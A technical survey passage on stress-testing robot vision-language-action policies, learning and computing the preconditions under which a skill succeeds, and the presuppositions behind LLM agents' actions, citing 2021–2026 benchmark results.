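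Splitting a condition into parts can be just as informative. The object-layout variants either add clutter or move the target object. For five of the models, adding clutter made little difference, but moving the target sharply reduced success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the objects stand.

After a version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied scenes, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate from changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new demonstrations varied the camera but not the starting pose.

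### How far newer models have moved

Several models from 2026 do better on the same variants without having trained on them. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a total of 82.5%, *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) 80.2% and *RoboSeed* (2026) 80.0%. But *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, reports 69.2%, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier.

Policies still tend to do worst when the camera or the starting pose changes. The model in *RoboSeed* succeeded in 94.9% of the lighting variants but only 65.7% of the camera variants and 60.8% of the starting-pose variants. Across the six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), average success was 58.3% under camera changes and 60.4% under robot changes. Training on varied data raised the total score in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* to 91.8% but left the starting-pose score at 71.0%.

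*ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict future video. Its total score of 87.8% is higher than that of any model trained only on the original demonstrations. It scores 96.2% from changed starting poses and 96.4% with image noise, but its camera score of 60.9% is barely above OpenVLA-OFT's, and its layout score of 58.4% is well below OpenVLA-OFT's. A team that plans to keep the camera fixed but rearrange the shelves would be better off with a model that has a lower total but a higher layout score.

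There is also a problem with the total itself. The paper defines it as all successes divided by all attempts, which means weighting each condition's score by its number of variants:

total = Σ (variants × score) / 10,030.

With the published scores, this comes to 82.8%, not 87.8%, so either the total or at least one of the scores must be wrong. The difference matters because the same table gives π0.5, the successor to the π0 model mentioned earlier, a total between the two, 85.7%, which matches its columns. Other published results have similar mismatches. *REKI* (2026) recalculated the totals of two other models because the published totals didn't match the per-condition scores.

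"The camera has moved" can describe several conditions. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests changes in hardware setup. At the strongest level of change, eight models averaged 44.8% success after a change in the fixed camera's position, 59.6% after a change in its orientation and 89.0% after a change in the wrist camera's mount. The assumptions that these stay the same deserve separate entries in an assumption register, since different events would void them.

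### Moving only the camera

A wrist camera makes it hard to measure how much a policy relies on the fixed camera's position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore masked the wrist image during both training and testing. The study fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations filmed from the fixed camera's usual position. The policy succeeded in 91.1% of runs with the camera in that position and in 16.8% when the camera was moved. Changing the camera's distance was the most damaging, reducing success to 1.1%, while turning it in place reduced success to 45.7%.

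In most of the variants, the moved camera still shows enough to do the task, so a lack of visual information can't explain the failures there. To test a remedy, Huang and colleagues reset the simulator to states from the original demonstrations and rendered each state from two viewpoints, which gave 338,575 pairs of images with the same correct action. A policy trained on these pairs succeeded in 87.2% of the camera variants, using the same single image and no information about where the camera was.

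Their training also penalises the policy for predicting different actions from the two images. Let v₀ and vₚ be the predictions from the original and moved cameras, u the target from the demonstration, and λ the weight of the extra penalty. The loss is

½‖v₀ − u‖² + ½‖vₚ − u‖² + λ‖v₀ − vₚ‖² = ‖v̄ − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖δ‖²,

where v̄ is the average of the two predictions and δ is half their difference. The demonstrated action appears only in the first term on the right. The extra penalty therefore adds no new target, and only makes disagreement between the views more costly. With the settings they used, and allowing for how their code averages the terms, it multiplies that cost by about 2.8.

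Most of the improvement came from the varied images, since training on the same pairs without the extra penalty already gave 79.8% success. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to pairs that showed different states, success fell to 25.8%, so general smoothing of the policy's output does not explain the gain. On a real robot, success from a camera position not in the training data rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

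### Starting from a failed grasp

Contact is harder to change in isolation than camera position. A missed grasp leaves the arm, gripper and object in a particular state, and a tester who invents that state may choose one that never occurs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, instead collected states from failures that arose when six policies ran on 130 simulated tasks without interference. A vision-language model identified from video when each run first went wrong, and the researchers retrieved the simulator's state from that point. The model also classified each failure, and four people experienced in operating robots remotely reviewed the classifications.

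The resulting 2,178 starting states fall into four levels, according to what the robot has to do next:

1. **Retry.** The object is where it was, so the robot can repeat the action.
2. **Adapt.** The object has shifted or tipped over but is still usable, so the robot needs a different grip or approach.
3. **Restore the object.** The robot must first put the object back into a usable position.
4. **Restore the surroundings.** Something else now blocks the task, and the robot must move it.

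One of the failures they collected shows the contact assumption directly. A policy misses a black bowl, then carries its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, behaving like the timing policy in the toy example.

On the Spatial suite, where the robot places a bowl on a plate, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.6% of standard runs and in 15.6% of runs that began from a failure state. On the other three suites, its success rate from failure states was between 19% and 33%. This version of the model differs from the one in the table above because Liu and colleagues rebuilt it on a different vision-language network.

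The 82-point fall reflects more than reliance on contact, because many of the states also involve tipped objects or an awkwardly bent arm. The testers also moved objects by up to 2 cm and began half of the runs with the gripper closed. The retry level comes closest to removing only the grasp, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 40.8% of Spatial runs at that level. That figure may be wrong, since seven of the model's sixteen scores by level and suite are identical to π0's, possibly because of a copying error.

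Liu and colleagues tried to improve recovery by adding 3,184 human demonstrations that began from failure states. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT's success from such states rose from 23.0% to 25.4%, and that of GR00T N1.5, another VLA, rose from 17.8% to 21.2%. Standard success hardly changed. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve, but GR00T N1.5 failed in 13.5% of standard runs and gained only 0.7 points. Training a policy to recover from failed states is apparently not enough if it can't detect that it has entered one. A separate monitor that catches missed grasps could supply that signal. Giving OpenVLA-OFT earlier video frames as well as the current one helped slightly more than the extra demonstrations, raising its average success from failure states from 23.0% to 26.8%.

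The robot also recovered less often as its action chunks grew from 4 movements to 32. A chunk is a series of movements that the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. At 20 movements a second, a 4-movement chunk lasts 0.2 seconds and a 32-movement chunk lasts 1.6, which is long enough for the robot to set off without the bowl.

### Changing an input instead of the scene

A change in the scene usually changes several of a policy's inputs at once. A missed grasp, for example, alters the camera image, the gripper's reading and the recorded position of the object. To separate the effects of these inputs, a tester can keep the scene fixed, edit one input and see whether the policy's next action changes.

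*VREgo* (Yu, 2026) used this method on a policy trained on 40 demonstrations that a person recorded with a virtual-reality headset. The task was to put a block on a tray and then a cube on the block. In simulation, the policy placed the block in 94 of 100 layouts but completed both steps in only two. Most often, it set the block down but never let go of it.

The policy received an image, the positions of the hand and objects, and a value for whether the gripper was open or closed. Yu took one episode, in which the policy was called 155 times to choose its next movements, and repeated each call with one input altered. Flipping the gripper value flipped the next grasp command in 146 of the 155 calls. Blanking the image had no effect on that command. So the policy mostly continued whatever the gripper was already doing.

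While the gripper was closed, 144 of the policy's 155 plans included releasing the block, always at the 48th of 50 steps. But the control program carried out only the first eight steps of each plan before requesting a new one. Nothing had moved, so the new plan again put the release at step 48. After Yu retrained the policy on edited recordings and made the program continue through any planned release, no episode ended with the gripper still holding the block. This result complicates the advice to use short chunks, which help a robot react to a missed grasp. A policy trained on demonstrations with pauses may need longer chunks to get past a pause.

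Yu's probe covers one episode of one policy, and that policy received the object positions separately from the image, so the result does not mean that the policy could work without knowing where the objects were. Yu also found an assumption about contact in the software around the network, which recorded the nearest object as held when the gripper closed within 20 cm of it. The gripper often closed several centimetres short of the cube, and the policy then moved the empty gripper to the block.

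The same approach can show whether a policy follows its instructions. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 79.5% of the time, which could mean that it handles paraphrases well or that it makes little use of the text. They therefore tried leaving the instruction blank, and success on LIBERO's Object suite barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the model usually still fetched the original one.

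In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues repeated the replacement test with four newer policies, including π0.5 and the world action model FastWAM. Every object they asked for was visible and within reach. Depending on the policy, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. The two policies they tested on real robots behaved similarly.

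These policies do respond to language, but they seem to use the instruction mainly when the scene leaves the task open. On the Goal suite, where one scene serves ten different tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%. On the Object suite, where the scene largely indicates the target, the policies still succeeded in 49% to 87% of runs with a random sentence. If a customer asks for an unusual task in a familiar scene, the robot is therefore likely to do the usual task instead.

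Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the requested object from the internal signals of two of the policies, and the classifiers were almost always right. These two policies therefore represent the requested object but largely fail to act on it. A developer who looked only at the internal signals might wrongly conclude that the policies follow instructions.

### How many runs a test needs

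The audit's 3/n rule also applies when a policy succeeds in all n runs under a changed condition. The exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is noticeably below 3/n when n is small. After ten perfect runs, the bound is still 26%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 perfect runs, or 93 runs if one fails. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 perfect runs.

A success rate near 50%, measured over 200 runs, has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Testers can measure a fall in success more precisely by pairing each changed run with an unchanged run that has the same task and starting positions. This removes the variation between easy and hard tasks. Suppose a policy succeeds in 180 of 200 unchanged runs and 160 of 200 changed ones, a fall of 10 points. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the margin of error is 6.9 points. If they are paired, and 22 pairs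 went from success to failure while two went the other way, the margin is 4.6 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, used paired runs to compare seven policies. They applied 22 changes at three strengths to 40 tasks, with five random seeds each:

40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 runs per policy,

plus 200 unchanged runs for comparison. Hiding part of the camera image did the most damage, leaving the policies with about a third of their normal success on average. Other changes affected the policies very differently. Adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction almost eliminated success for two of them, even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73% of theirs.

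Testing a change at several strengths shows where a policy begins to fail. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate with slight motion blur, 28.6% with moderate blur and 2.2% with strong blur, so a result from only one strength would poorly summarize how much it relies on a sharp image.

Conditions can also combine, but Chen and colleagues tested only single changes. A set of k conditions contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the 22 changes make 231 pairs. At 600 runs per pair, the number they used for each single change, testing every pair would take 138,600 runs for one policy.

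A real robot allows far fewer. Take the bottle-moving arm, with 12 conditions left over from an audit and a working week of 40 hours to test them. If an attempt takes two minutes, including putting everything back, the team can make 1,200. They might spend them as follows:

| Stage | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged baseline | 60 | 2 |
| Screening: 12 conditions, 10 runs each | 120 | 4 |
| Nine conditions that passed, 50 more runs each | 450 | 15 |
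| Nine pairs of those conditions, 60 runs each | 540 | 18 |
| Total | 1,170 | 39 |

Ten runs are enough to expose strong reliance. A change that makes the policy fail half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing the screening. One that makes it fail one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing, but only about a 0.2% chance of getting through all 60 runs without a failure. The plan is based on three conditions failing the screening. The team can then retrain the policy on those conditions or forbid them in its operating instructions.

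Each condition that passes all 60 runs has an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Nine such bounds do not give 95% confidence that all nine are right. Reaching that confidence would take 102 perfect runs for each condition, leaving time to test three pairs of conditions instead of nine. The nine conditions that passed make 36 pairs, so the team has to leave most pairs untested either way. It should probably test pairs of conditions that are likely to occur together, such as a wet bottle and a new type of bottle. Testing all 4,096 combinations of the 12 conditions 60 times each would take more than 11 months of continuous operation.

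### Interactions, missing conditions and simulators

Predictions from single-change tests can overestimate how well a policy copes with two changes at once. Suppose a policy succeeds in 96% of unchanged runs, 60% with a moved camera and 90% in dim light. If each change multiplies success by its own factor, regardless of the other, the policy should succeed in 0.60 × 0.90 / 0.96, or about 56%, of runs with both. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under six changes, alone and in pairs, with 2,000 runs each. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when success with both changes is below the rate predicted this way, and it was consistently negative.

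A test also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, but none delays the robot's commands. When Chen and colleagues delayed commands by five control steps, the seven policies kept between 16% and 45% of their normal success. A policy could have a perfect score on LIBERO-Plus and still fail on a slow network connection. Developers can train a classifier on their completed trials to predict success under conditions between those they tested, but it will not reveal a condition that no trial varied.

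Simulators further limit which conditions researchers can change. Chen and colleagues could halve or double an object's friction because their simulator has a parameter for it, but it may have none for glue residue on a gripper pad. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully reflect the sensor noise, control errors and hardware limits of physical robots.

Real-robot trials are often too few to show whether a policy relies on a condition. *ΔWAM* used three robot trials for each task and condition, and three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. In the real-robot tests by Huang and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, the effects went in the same direction as in their simulations but differed in size. A team with one robot and one week could therefore reasonably use simulation to choose which 12 conditions to test on the robot.

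## Learning or computing the conditions under which a policy succeeds

Perturbation tests give success rates only for the conditions tested, and a robot in use may encounter a state that matches none of them. To get a general rule that covers such states, developers can train a classifier on past attempts to predict success, or they can compute the conditions for success from a model of the robot and a statement of what must never happen.

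### Initiation sets

Liang, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Task Planning with Learned Skill Effect Models for Lifelong Robotic Manipulation*, write a skill's initiation set, the states from which a robot may start it, as a function

I(x, θ) → {0, 1},

where x is the state of the scene and θ holds the skill's settings, such as where to put an object down. The function returns 1 if the robot may run the skill from x with those settings.

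The word "may" can be read loosely or strictly. In that study, a table-sweeping skill met its precondition if the robot would sweep anything at all, a condition simple enough to write by hand. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter meaning, the states from which the policy will succeed, and nobody can list those states by hand for a neural network. Since a skill rarely works every time, a practical definition applies the threshold τ from earlier to the probability of success from each starting state.

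A robot that runs several skills in a row needs each skill to end inside the next one's initiation set. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that in practice these sets are classifiers that output probabilities, so two skills can be chained only with some probability. If each of three transitions succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all three succeed about 73% of the time.

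### Training a classifier on successes and failures

To train a precondition classifier, developers put the robot in many different states, run the skill from each, and record y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. They then train a network to output a number q between 0 and 1, with the penalty

−y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

If runs from some state succeed with probability p, the average penalty for predicting q is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. With enough data, the classifier therefore estimates the probability of success, even though every label is a yes or no. The developer chooses how high q must be before the robot may start. A higher threshold usually improves precision, the share of approved starts that succeed, but lowers recall, the share of good starts that the classifier approves.

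Real attempts at a skill are slow to collect. Sharma and Kroemer (2020), in *Relational Learning for Skill Preconditions*, needed fewer because they first taught a network how pairs of objects affect each other. In about 100,000 simulated scenes, they held one object still, pushed another in various directions and recorded how it moved, turned and made contact. The network learned to describe each scene with 256 numbers, which were similar for scenes where the same pushes had similar effects. A second network combined the descriptions of all the pairs in a real scene to predict whether a skill would work.

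For a skill that sweeps objects lying in a line, the method learned from 25 real scenes, each containing three or four objects. On scenes with six objects of new shapes and sizes, it had a weighted F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). A network that took in the whole scene as one 3D image scored 0.66.

Sharma and Kroemer also predicted whether a stack of blocks would stay up if the robot removed a particular one. On stacks of seven blocks, their relational method scored 0.90, while copying the scene into a simulator and removing the block there scored 0.73. The 3D scans were noisy and often showed blocks partly inside each other, so the simulated stack didn't match the real one.

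Success is particularly hard to predict when a robot has to push an object against its surroundings. A gripper can't get its fingers around a book in the corner of a shelf, for example, so the robot must first slide or tip the book out. In *Learning Preconditions of Hybrid Force-Velocity Controllers for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Liang, Cheng and Kroemer (2022) used controllers that press in one direction to maintain contact and control the hand's speed in the others. Such controllers normally need an accurate model of the object and continuous tracking of its position, but a shelf blocks too much of the view for the robot to get either. They did without both and trained a classifier to predict which attempts would still work.

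An attempt counted as a success if the object moved more than 1.5 cm or turned more than 20°, ended within 7 cm and 60° of its target pose, and stayed still after the hand let go. These limits are loose because the planner can correct an error of a few centimetres with its next action. The classifier learned from 440,000 simulated attempts with varied object sizes, masses, friction and shelf dimensions. Its inputs were the visible 3D points of the scene, the planned point of contact and the target.

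In simulation, a planner that used the classifier to discard unpromising actions completed 73.2% of its tasks, compared with 51.5% for one that treated every action as feasible. Another passage in the paper gives these rates as 74.7% and 48.9%. Liang and colleagues also trained the network to predict where the object would end up. Its predictions were off by 2.3 cm on average, compared with 3.4 cm when assuming that the object reaches its target. Yet when the planner used these predictions, it completed only 59.1% of its tasks. The paper doesn't explain why the success rate fell despite the smaller average error.

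### Choosing which attempts to make

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports that 250 skill executions on a real robot took 45 to 75 minutes. At that pace, 440,000 executions would take 55 to 92 days without a break. A robot that learns from real attempts therefore has to choose informative ones.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) looks for attempts that will produce a mix of successes and failures, because a record with no failures can't show what a skill requires, as the toy gripper's 100 perfect demonstrations illustrated. The system starts with no preconditions. If a success and a failure of the same skill both satisfy the skill's current preconditions, something is missing from them. The system then gives the pair to a foundation model, a large pretrained model that handles text and images,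 and asks for a new predicate that distinguishes the two. It keeps the predicate only if it helps explain the whole record of attempts.

The result is a list of conditions in words, which a person can copy into an assumption register. The method assumes that the same start always leads to the same outcome and that the robot can tell whether it succeeded. But in the 250-execution trials, about 5% of runs went wrong for reasons outside the skill's preconditions, and a learner that had to account for every failure would add spurious conditions for those runs. Yang and colleagues tolerate some errors when they score a predicate. Even so, if two bottles look identical but one has an oily surface, the foundation model cannot form the right predicate from the images.

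### Finding a reliable start in a new kitchen

A team that has bought a trained policy may need only one good place to start it from. Li, Zhao and Yu (2026) describe a method of searching for one in *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition*. They kept a VLA's weights fixed and varied where the robot stood in simulated kitchens, by up to 25 cm, 20 cm and 30° from a reference position in front of a drawer.

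The method first uses several predictors to rank candidate positions from records of other kitchens. The search takes top candidates from every ranking, because any one predictor may transfer badly to the new kitchen. When the robot succeeds from a position there, it tries that position up to six more times. In the strictest version, the search accepts the position after five successes in these repeat runs. The first success doesn't count, because it is the reason the search selected the position. After a rejection, the search moves on, for example to positions far from those already tried or close to ones that worked. If it uses up its budget of runs, it returns no position.

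For opening a drawer, the method used an average of 8.1 runs per kitchen, and the positions it returned succeeded in 76.7% of separate confirmation runs. A search that ignored the old records used 20 runs and reached 72.5%. The difference was larger when the robot had to open the drawer and then complete a second task. With ten runs allowed in each of only 12 kitchens, the method found a reliable position in 41.7% of kitchens for one of these two-part tasks and 58.3% for the other. The search without the records found one in 8.3% and 16.7%. With 20 runs allowed, the two did almost equally well.

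In one of the two-part tasks, 37.5% of the runs that opened the drawer failed afterwards. A position can therefore be in the initiation set for opening the drawer but not in the one for the whole task.

When Li and colleagues reused the best position from the old records, it was unreliable in 7 of 12 kitchens for one task and 11 of 12 for the other. The five-out-of-six check rejected all of these unreliable positions, but it is only a screening test. A position that works half the time has an 11% chance (7/64) of passing, and one that works 70% of the time has a 42% chance.

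The threshold for "reliable" is also low. With 20 runs allowed, the search found reliable positions in two-thirds of the kitchens. Confirmed success averaged about 33% over all the kitchens, counting zero wherever the search returned nothing, so the reliable positions led to success on both tasks at most about half the time on average. A developer who needs 95% would have to set a much higher threshold and would probably find fewer positions.

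### What a learned classifier takes for granted

A precondition classifier is itself a trained network, so it has unstated assumptions of its own. One is that conditions it can't observe are as common in operation as they were in training. If h stands for such a condition, the classifier learns the average

q(x) = Σ P(h | x) × p(x, h),

where P(h | x) is how often h accompanied the observation x in the training data. Take the arm that lifts dry bottles 96% of the time and wet ones 30%. If one training bottle in ten was wet and the camera can't tell, q is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.89. On a day when every bottle is wet, the classifier still predicts 89% success and the arm succeeds 30% of the time.

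For the shelf robot, the simulator supplied these averages, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 79% in simulation to 69% in 61 real executions. Its precision fell from 78% to 53%, so nearly half of the actions it approved failed. Precision fell partly because the real attempts were harder. The published rates imply that about 34% of them succeeded, against roughly 47% in the simulated test, and that difference alone would have reduced precision to about 68%. But the classifier also approved around 40% of the real attempts that failed, twice the share in simulation. Liang and colleagues point out that their real labels relied on imperfect position estimates, so the true performance may be better.

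They also gave the classifier the direction each surface faced. This made no difference in simulation but made predictions much worse on real scans, because they measure those directions poorly. Simulated tests alone would not have exposed this dependence on clean scans. A classifier's accuracy can also depend on the number of objects in its training scenes. When Sharma and Kroemer trained a food-cutting classifier on scenes with at most one irrelevant object, it scored 0.80 on scenes with two. After training with up to two, it scored 0.96 on scenes with four.

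A classifier's predictions also depend on the policy staying the same. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains that old attempts become invalid as an agent learns, because they record what an earlier version of the policy could do. An assumption register therefore needs a separate entry for "the classifier predicts success correctly", and any update to the policy's weights should void that entry.

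### The weakest assumption

Computing a condition avoids the dependence on sampled attempts. In Jackson's formula E, S ⊢ R, engineers who know what the machine does (S) and what must hold (R) can solve for what the surroundings must be like (E). Some answers are uselessly strict. A robot that nobody ever switches on will never drop a bottle. The useful answer is the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the surroundings that still guarantees the property. For a component M and a property P, it is the condition A such that, for any surroundings N,

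M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A.

The "if" makes the condition sufficient, and the "only if" makes it the weakest such condition, because any surroundings that A excludes could lead to a violation.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to machines that use a neural network to interpret camera images. It models only the conventional parts, the controller and the physics, and treats the camera and network as part of the surroundings. The model allows the network to output any estimate at any time. The analysis doesn't use the network's weights, the images or the lighting. It produces a condition on the sequence of estimates, and any network that meets this condition keeps the machine safe.

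The model is a labelled transition system, a finite set of states joined by arrows, each of which carries the name of an event. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Add an error state that the model enters whenever the property fails, and hide the events that the final condition may not mention.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden event or a change in the machine's physical state can lead from some state to the error, mark that state as an error too, because the network can't prevent such events.
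3. Group the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If one state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Wherever the model never produces some event, draw an arrow for it to an extra state from which anything is allowed.
5. Delete the error state and every arrow into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

### A three-event example

In this example, a learned policy sends an arm two commands, close and lift. A third event, contact, occurs when the closed gripper takes hold of the bottle. The property is that the arm never lifts without the bottle. The model leaves out the policy and so allows either command at any time. The table shows where each event leads, with a dash for events the model never produces.

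| State | close | contact | lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Empty | – | Error |
| Empty (closed on nothing) | Empty, after reopening | Holding | Error |
| Holding | – | – | Lifted |
| Lifted | – | – | – |

Suppose first that the final condition may mention all three events. Step 1 produces the two arrows into Error. Step 2 changes nothing because contact never leads to an error, and step 3 changes nothing because every sequence of events leads to exactly one state. Step 4 fills in the dashes, and step 5 deletes the two bad lifts. The remaining condition allows a lift only after a close and then a contact. For example, it allows "close, close, contact, lift" but not "close, lift". In the earlier toy example, the contact policy meets this condition, and the timing policy breaks it at the first missed closure.

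Without the contact sensor, the condition can mention only close and lift. After a close, the gripper may be empty or holding the bottle, and because step 1 hides contact, step 3 puts those two states in one group. A lift from that group might be an error, so step 5 deletes every lift. The only policy that meets the condition opens and closes the gripper forever. Contact has become an assumption that can't be checked, and no rule about the commands alone can make lifting safe.

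The answer also depends on the table being right. The dash under "close" in the Holding row means that the arm never reopens its gripper while holding a bottle. If the real arm does reopen it, the bottle drops. The computed condition still allows the next lift, because step 4 permits anything after an event that the model rules out. If the engineers add to the table a slip that no sensor detects, the five steps again forbid every lift.

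### A taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the method on an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35° of its direction. The researchers divided distance and heading into three ranges each, giving nine possible estimates. They first confirmed that the system was safe if every estimate was correct, so any danger had to come from errors in the network's estimates. The model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and the weakest assumption expressed only in terms of the estimates had seven states.

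This assumption was usable, unlike the one for the gripper without a contact sensor, because each estimate leads to a known steering command and each command to a known movement. A monitor can therefore calculate the aircraft's position by dead reckoning from the estimates so far. The calculation assumes that the aircraft started on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and moves as the model predicts.

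A program can use the assumption as a runtime check by following its arrows as estimates arrive and aborting when an estimate has no arrow. The researchers combined this monitor with error rates measured on 11,108 images and confirmed that the modelled aircraft never broke either rule. However, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. Any fixed chance of a forbidden estimate at each step has this effect. If that chance were 0.1% and the steps were independent, the monitor would abort 63% of runs by step 1,000.

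The same analysis can also produce local specifications, which are rules that testers can apply to a single image. This version keeps the aircraft's true position visible. For each true position from which some estimates lead to an error, a second algorithm lists the estimates that don't. The rules therefore allow wrong estimates that do no harm. For example, if the aircraft is well to one side and angled further outwards, the network is allowed to place it on the centre line if it gets the heading right, or to report a straight heading if it gets the side right. Either way, the controller gives the same correcting turn. An industrial partner was using the rules to work out requirements for the network. A network that satisfies every local rule also satisfies the full assumption, but testers can only check the rules on the images they have.

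Finer ranges quickly enlarge the model. With 101 ranges for distance and three for heading, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model has 92,709 states. The computation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop. A robot arm command made of seven numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, has ten million possible values, so engineers would have to group those values before attempting the same computation.

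### Asking a person to accept an assumption

A computed assumption may concern something only the user knows or controls. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues had a robot ask the user about such assumptions. Their system translates a spoken instruction into temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. It then tries to synthesise a controller that completes the task whatever the environment does within the stated rules.

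If this fails, the system adds what the robot currently sees and tries again. If that also fails, the system extracts a counter-strategy (a series of events in the environment that would defeat the robot) and derives an assumption that would rule it out. The robot might ask, "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If the user says yes, the system adds the assumption and tries again. It continues until it has a working controller or the user has rejected every suggestion. Some questions are also requests for help. For example, when a block sits on top of the red cube, the robot asks whether the user will remove it.

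The wording of the question about the blue block doesn't quite match the formula behind it, which requires the robot to see the block again and again. If the block stayed within reach but behind a box, the user's answer would be true and the formula false. The system can also ask only about conditions its designers have already defined, such as whether a block is visible or has another on top of it, so it would never ask whether the block is slippery.

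Boteanu and colleagues evaluated the language part of the system, which correctly interpreted 42 of 60 instructions even though it had trained on all of them. They did not measure how often people answer the robot's questions correctly. A user who accepts an assumption is predicting that it will hold, so the robot still needs a way to stop, or to relax the assumption during operation, if it turns out to be false.

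### Choosing between the two approaches

| | Learned classifier | Computed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | An estimated probability, for states like those in the data | No violation, if the model is right and the assumption holds |
| Data | Labelled attempts, from 25 real scenes to 440,000 simulated runs | No attempts, but a model of the machine and a formal property |
| Readability | Usually poor, though SkillWrapper's conditions are in words | Good when there are few states |
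| Scale | Works on images and 3D scans | Hundreds of output values; larger models need simplifying |

The guarantee in the right-hand column is stronger but depends on more conditions than may be apparent. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 321 guarantees and 423 supporting assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical machines. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when their systems contained such networks. Many of the safety guarantees held only from particular starting states, as the aircraft's guarantee does.

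Developers can combine the approaches by computing rules for the parts they can model and training classifiers for the rest. For the bottle-moving arm, the computed rule is that the arm may lift only after contact, and a classifier could judge from camera images whether contact has occurred. The weaker component limits the guarantee. If the gripper closes on nothing one time in ten and the classifier mistakes 2% of those empty closures for contact, the arm will lift without the bottle after about two closures in every thousand, even though the rule is correct.

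## What LLM agents take for granted about records, tools and users

A robot arm's preconditions are mostly physical facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the bottle. An LLM agent that cancels flights or edits accounts depends more on facts about records and people. It also needs certain files and software packages to exist, which a program can check before a command runs. Many of its other assumptions come from the wording of the request, and the agent can often check them by opening another record or asking the user.

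### Claims inside a request

A user who writes "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted, by using the word "the", that exactly one reservation fits the description. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition. One sign of a presupposition is that it survives negation, so a user who writes "Don't cancel the reservation" still takes for granted that there is one. Users also state claims outright, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." Both requests also rely on the unstated claim that the user has the right to make them.

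In conversation, people accept most presuppositions without discussion. Someone who hears "My sister is visiting" doesn't ask for proof that the speaker has one. The philosopher David Lewis observed in 1979 that listeners supply a missing presupposition "provided that nobody objects". Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to agents by treating a tool result as a possible objection. If the search for Sophia Silva returns one reservation and a total of two, the result contradicts the request's presupposition, and the agent should stop accepting it.

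### When an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues call an action licensed if every claim behind it is settled, resolved or disclosed before the user loses the chance to object. In symbols, an action is licensed exactly when, for every claim φ that the request relies on,

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

Here σ is the agent's evidence (as before, the world states compatible with what it has seen), and φ is the set of states in which the claim is true. A claim is settled when σ lies inside φ, as when a search that lists every match returns only one reservation. Q contains the claims the agent has put to the user as open questions, and V contains those the user has decided in favour of the action. A claim in both sets is resolved. The user can resolve which reservation to cancel by answering "The one on Friday", and can also authorise the action as it stands. D contains the claims the agent has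 told the user about while the action can still be undone. An agent has disclosed its doubt if it cancels one reservation, reports at once that another one matches, and can restore the first.

American agency law has a similar rule for human agents. Under a 1958 restatement of that law, agents who should realise that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways ordinarily have no authority to act on it.

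The rule for LLM agents doesn't depend on how likely a doubt is to be correct. If a search returns only the first match, the agent can't confirm that only one record fits, so it has to ask every time, however rare duplicates are. Suppose one request in 10,000 has a hidden duplicate and the first match is the wrong one half the time. Acting without asking then causes one error in 20,000 requests. If each question takes the user ten seconds, asking every time takes 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, for each error prevented. That is too long to spend preventing a misdirected newsletter, but perhaps not a deleted medical record. Other researchers have designed agents that weigh the burden of a question against its expected benefit, but those agents need an estimate of how common duplicates are, and that estimate can also be an unstated assumption.

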